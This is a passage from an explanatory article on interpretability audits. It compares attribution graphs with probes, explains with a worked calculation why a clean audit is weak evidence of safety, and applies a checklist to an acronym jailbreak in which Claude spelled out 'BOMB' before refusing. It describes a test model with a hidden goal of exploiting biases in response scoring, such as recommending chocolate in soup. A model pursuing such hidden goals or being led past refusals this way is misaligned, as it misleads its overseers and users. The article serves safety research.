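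Having someone who hasn't seen the model's explanation label the graph would be even safer, but it would add hours of work. Writing down predictions beforehand takes much less time. A prediction biases the result only if the researcher lets it guide the labelling.

### Would a simpler probe be enough?

A researcher might prefer a probe to a graph because so many things can go wrong with a graph. Lindsey and colleagues accept that once someone has a hypothesis, simpler tools such as probes may be enough to test it. In safety work, the hypothesis is often obvious. A probe for harmful requests, applied to each token of the acronym response, might have shown without a transcoder or hand-drawn groups that Claude recognised the request late.

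Lindsey and colleagues reply that finding the right hypothesis is often the hardest part. A probe for harm would not have led researchers to suspect that Claude had failed to combine "make" with "bomb". Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues treat the two approaches as complementary. They use graphs to propose explanations and more targeted methods to test them. They also acknowledge that purely behavioural experiments led to the discovery that chains of thought can be unfaithful.

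A probe combined with an intervention is probably enough to show when a model represents a request as harmful. Before a probe can help check whether the model followed the steps in its stated reasoning, someone has to work out which other steps it might have taken.

### Why finding nothing is weak evidence of safety

Lindsey and colleagues are optimistic about using attribution graphs to look for deception or hidden goals, but they warn against exaggerating how ready the method is. They see a very significant chance that it would miss the reasoning that matters. They say that in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, finding no problems could provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

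A rough calculation shows how modest. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that an audit would find such a goal a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.75}{0.10 \times 0.75 + 0.90} \approx 7.7\%.$$

The one-quarter figure is only an illustration, since the share of readable graphs is not a detection rate. If an audit caught 90% of hidden goals, the chance would fall to about 1%. Tracing more prompts helps only if the method misses different things each time. If the transcoder has no feature for the goal, the goal will not appear in any graph.

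A positive finding can be much stronger evidence. Like the model used to test the Jacobian lens, the model that Lindsey and colleagues traced had a hidden goal of exploiting biases in how its responses were scored. One feature for these biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the 100 when they removed the chat format. When they suppressed the bias features, the probability that the model would add an unrequested verse about its own poem fell from about 48% to 12%.

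Even though the researchers already knew about the hidden goal, its influence was easy to underestimate in one graph. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", which reflected a bias it had learned in training. The path through the bias features was weak, and several unrelated paths were stronger. But when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables". An auditor who followed only the strongest paths could have dismissed the original answer as an odd habit in recipes.

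### A checklist for judging a published case

The table applies eight questions to the claim that, in the acronym jailbreak, Claude kept going after writing "BOMB" because it had not yet represented the request as being about making a bomb.

| Question | The acronym claim |
|---|---|
| What does the claim explain, and at which token? | Why Claude continued instead of refusing after "BOMB". Claude gave no account of this, so there is no stated reasoning to judge. |
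| How did researchers choose the case? | From their successes. Changing one word of the phrase made an earlier refusal very likely. |
| If a step is missing, could the graph have shown it? | Yes. The "make a bomb" features are active on the open request, though an error node could hide another representation. |
| Did anyone check inactive features? | Yes, by measuring them directly on the "BOMB" token. |
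| Did an intervention change the original model's output more than a control did? | Yes. Supplying the specific feature raised the probability of "I" to 85%, while general "bomb" features reached 6% at most. |
| How strong was the intervention? | Ten times the feature's later level, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its normal size. |
| Who labelled the features, and when? | The researchers, before the interventions but not blind. |
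| Does evidence from outside the graph agree? | Partly. Claude fully answers a disguised question about detecting a bomb, but it also refuses a spelled-out request without any clear "make a bomb" feature. |

There is good evidence that a stronger "make a bomb" representation would have led Claude to refuse at that point. But we cannot tell whether its weakness was the only reason Claude continued. The spelled-out request shows that Claude can also refuse by another route, and the graph doesn't show why that route stayed inactive here.
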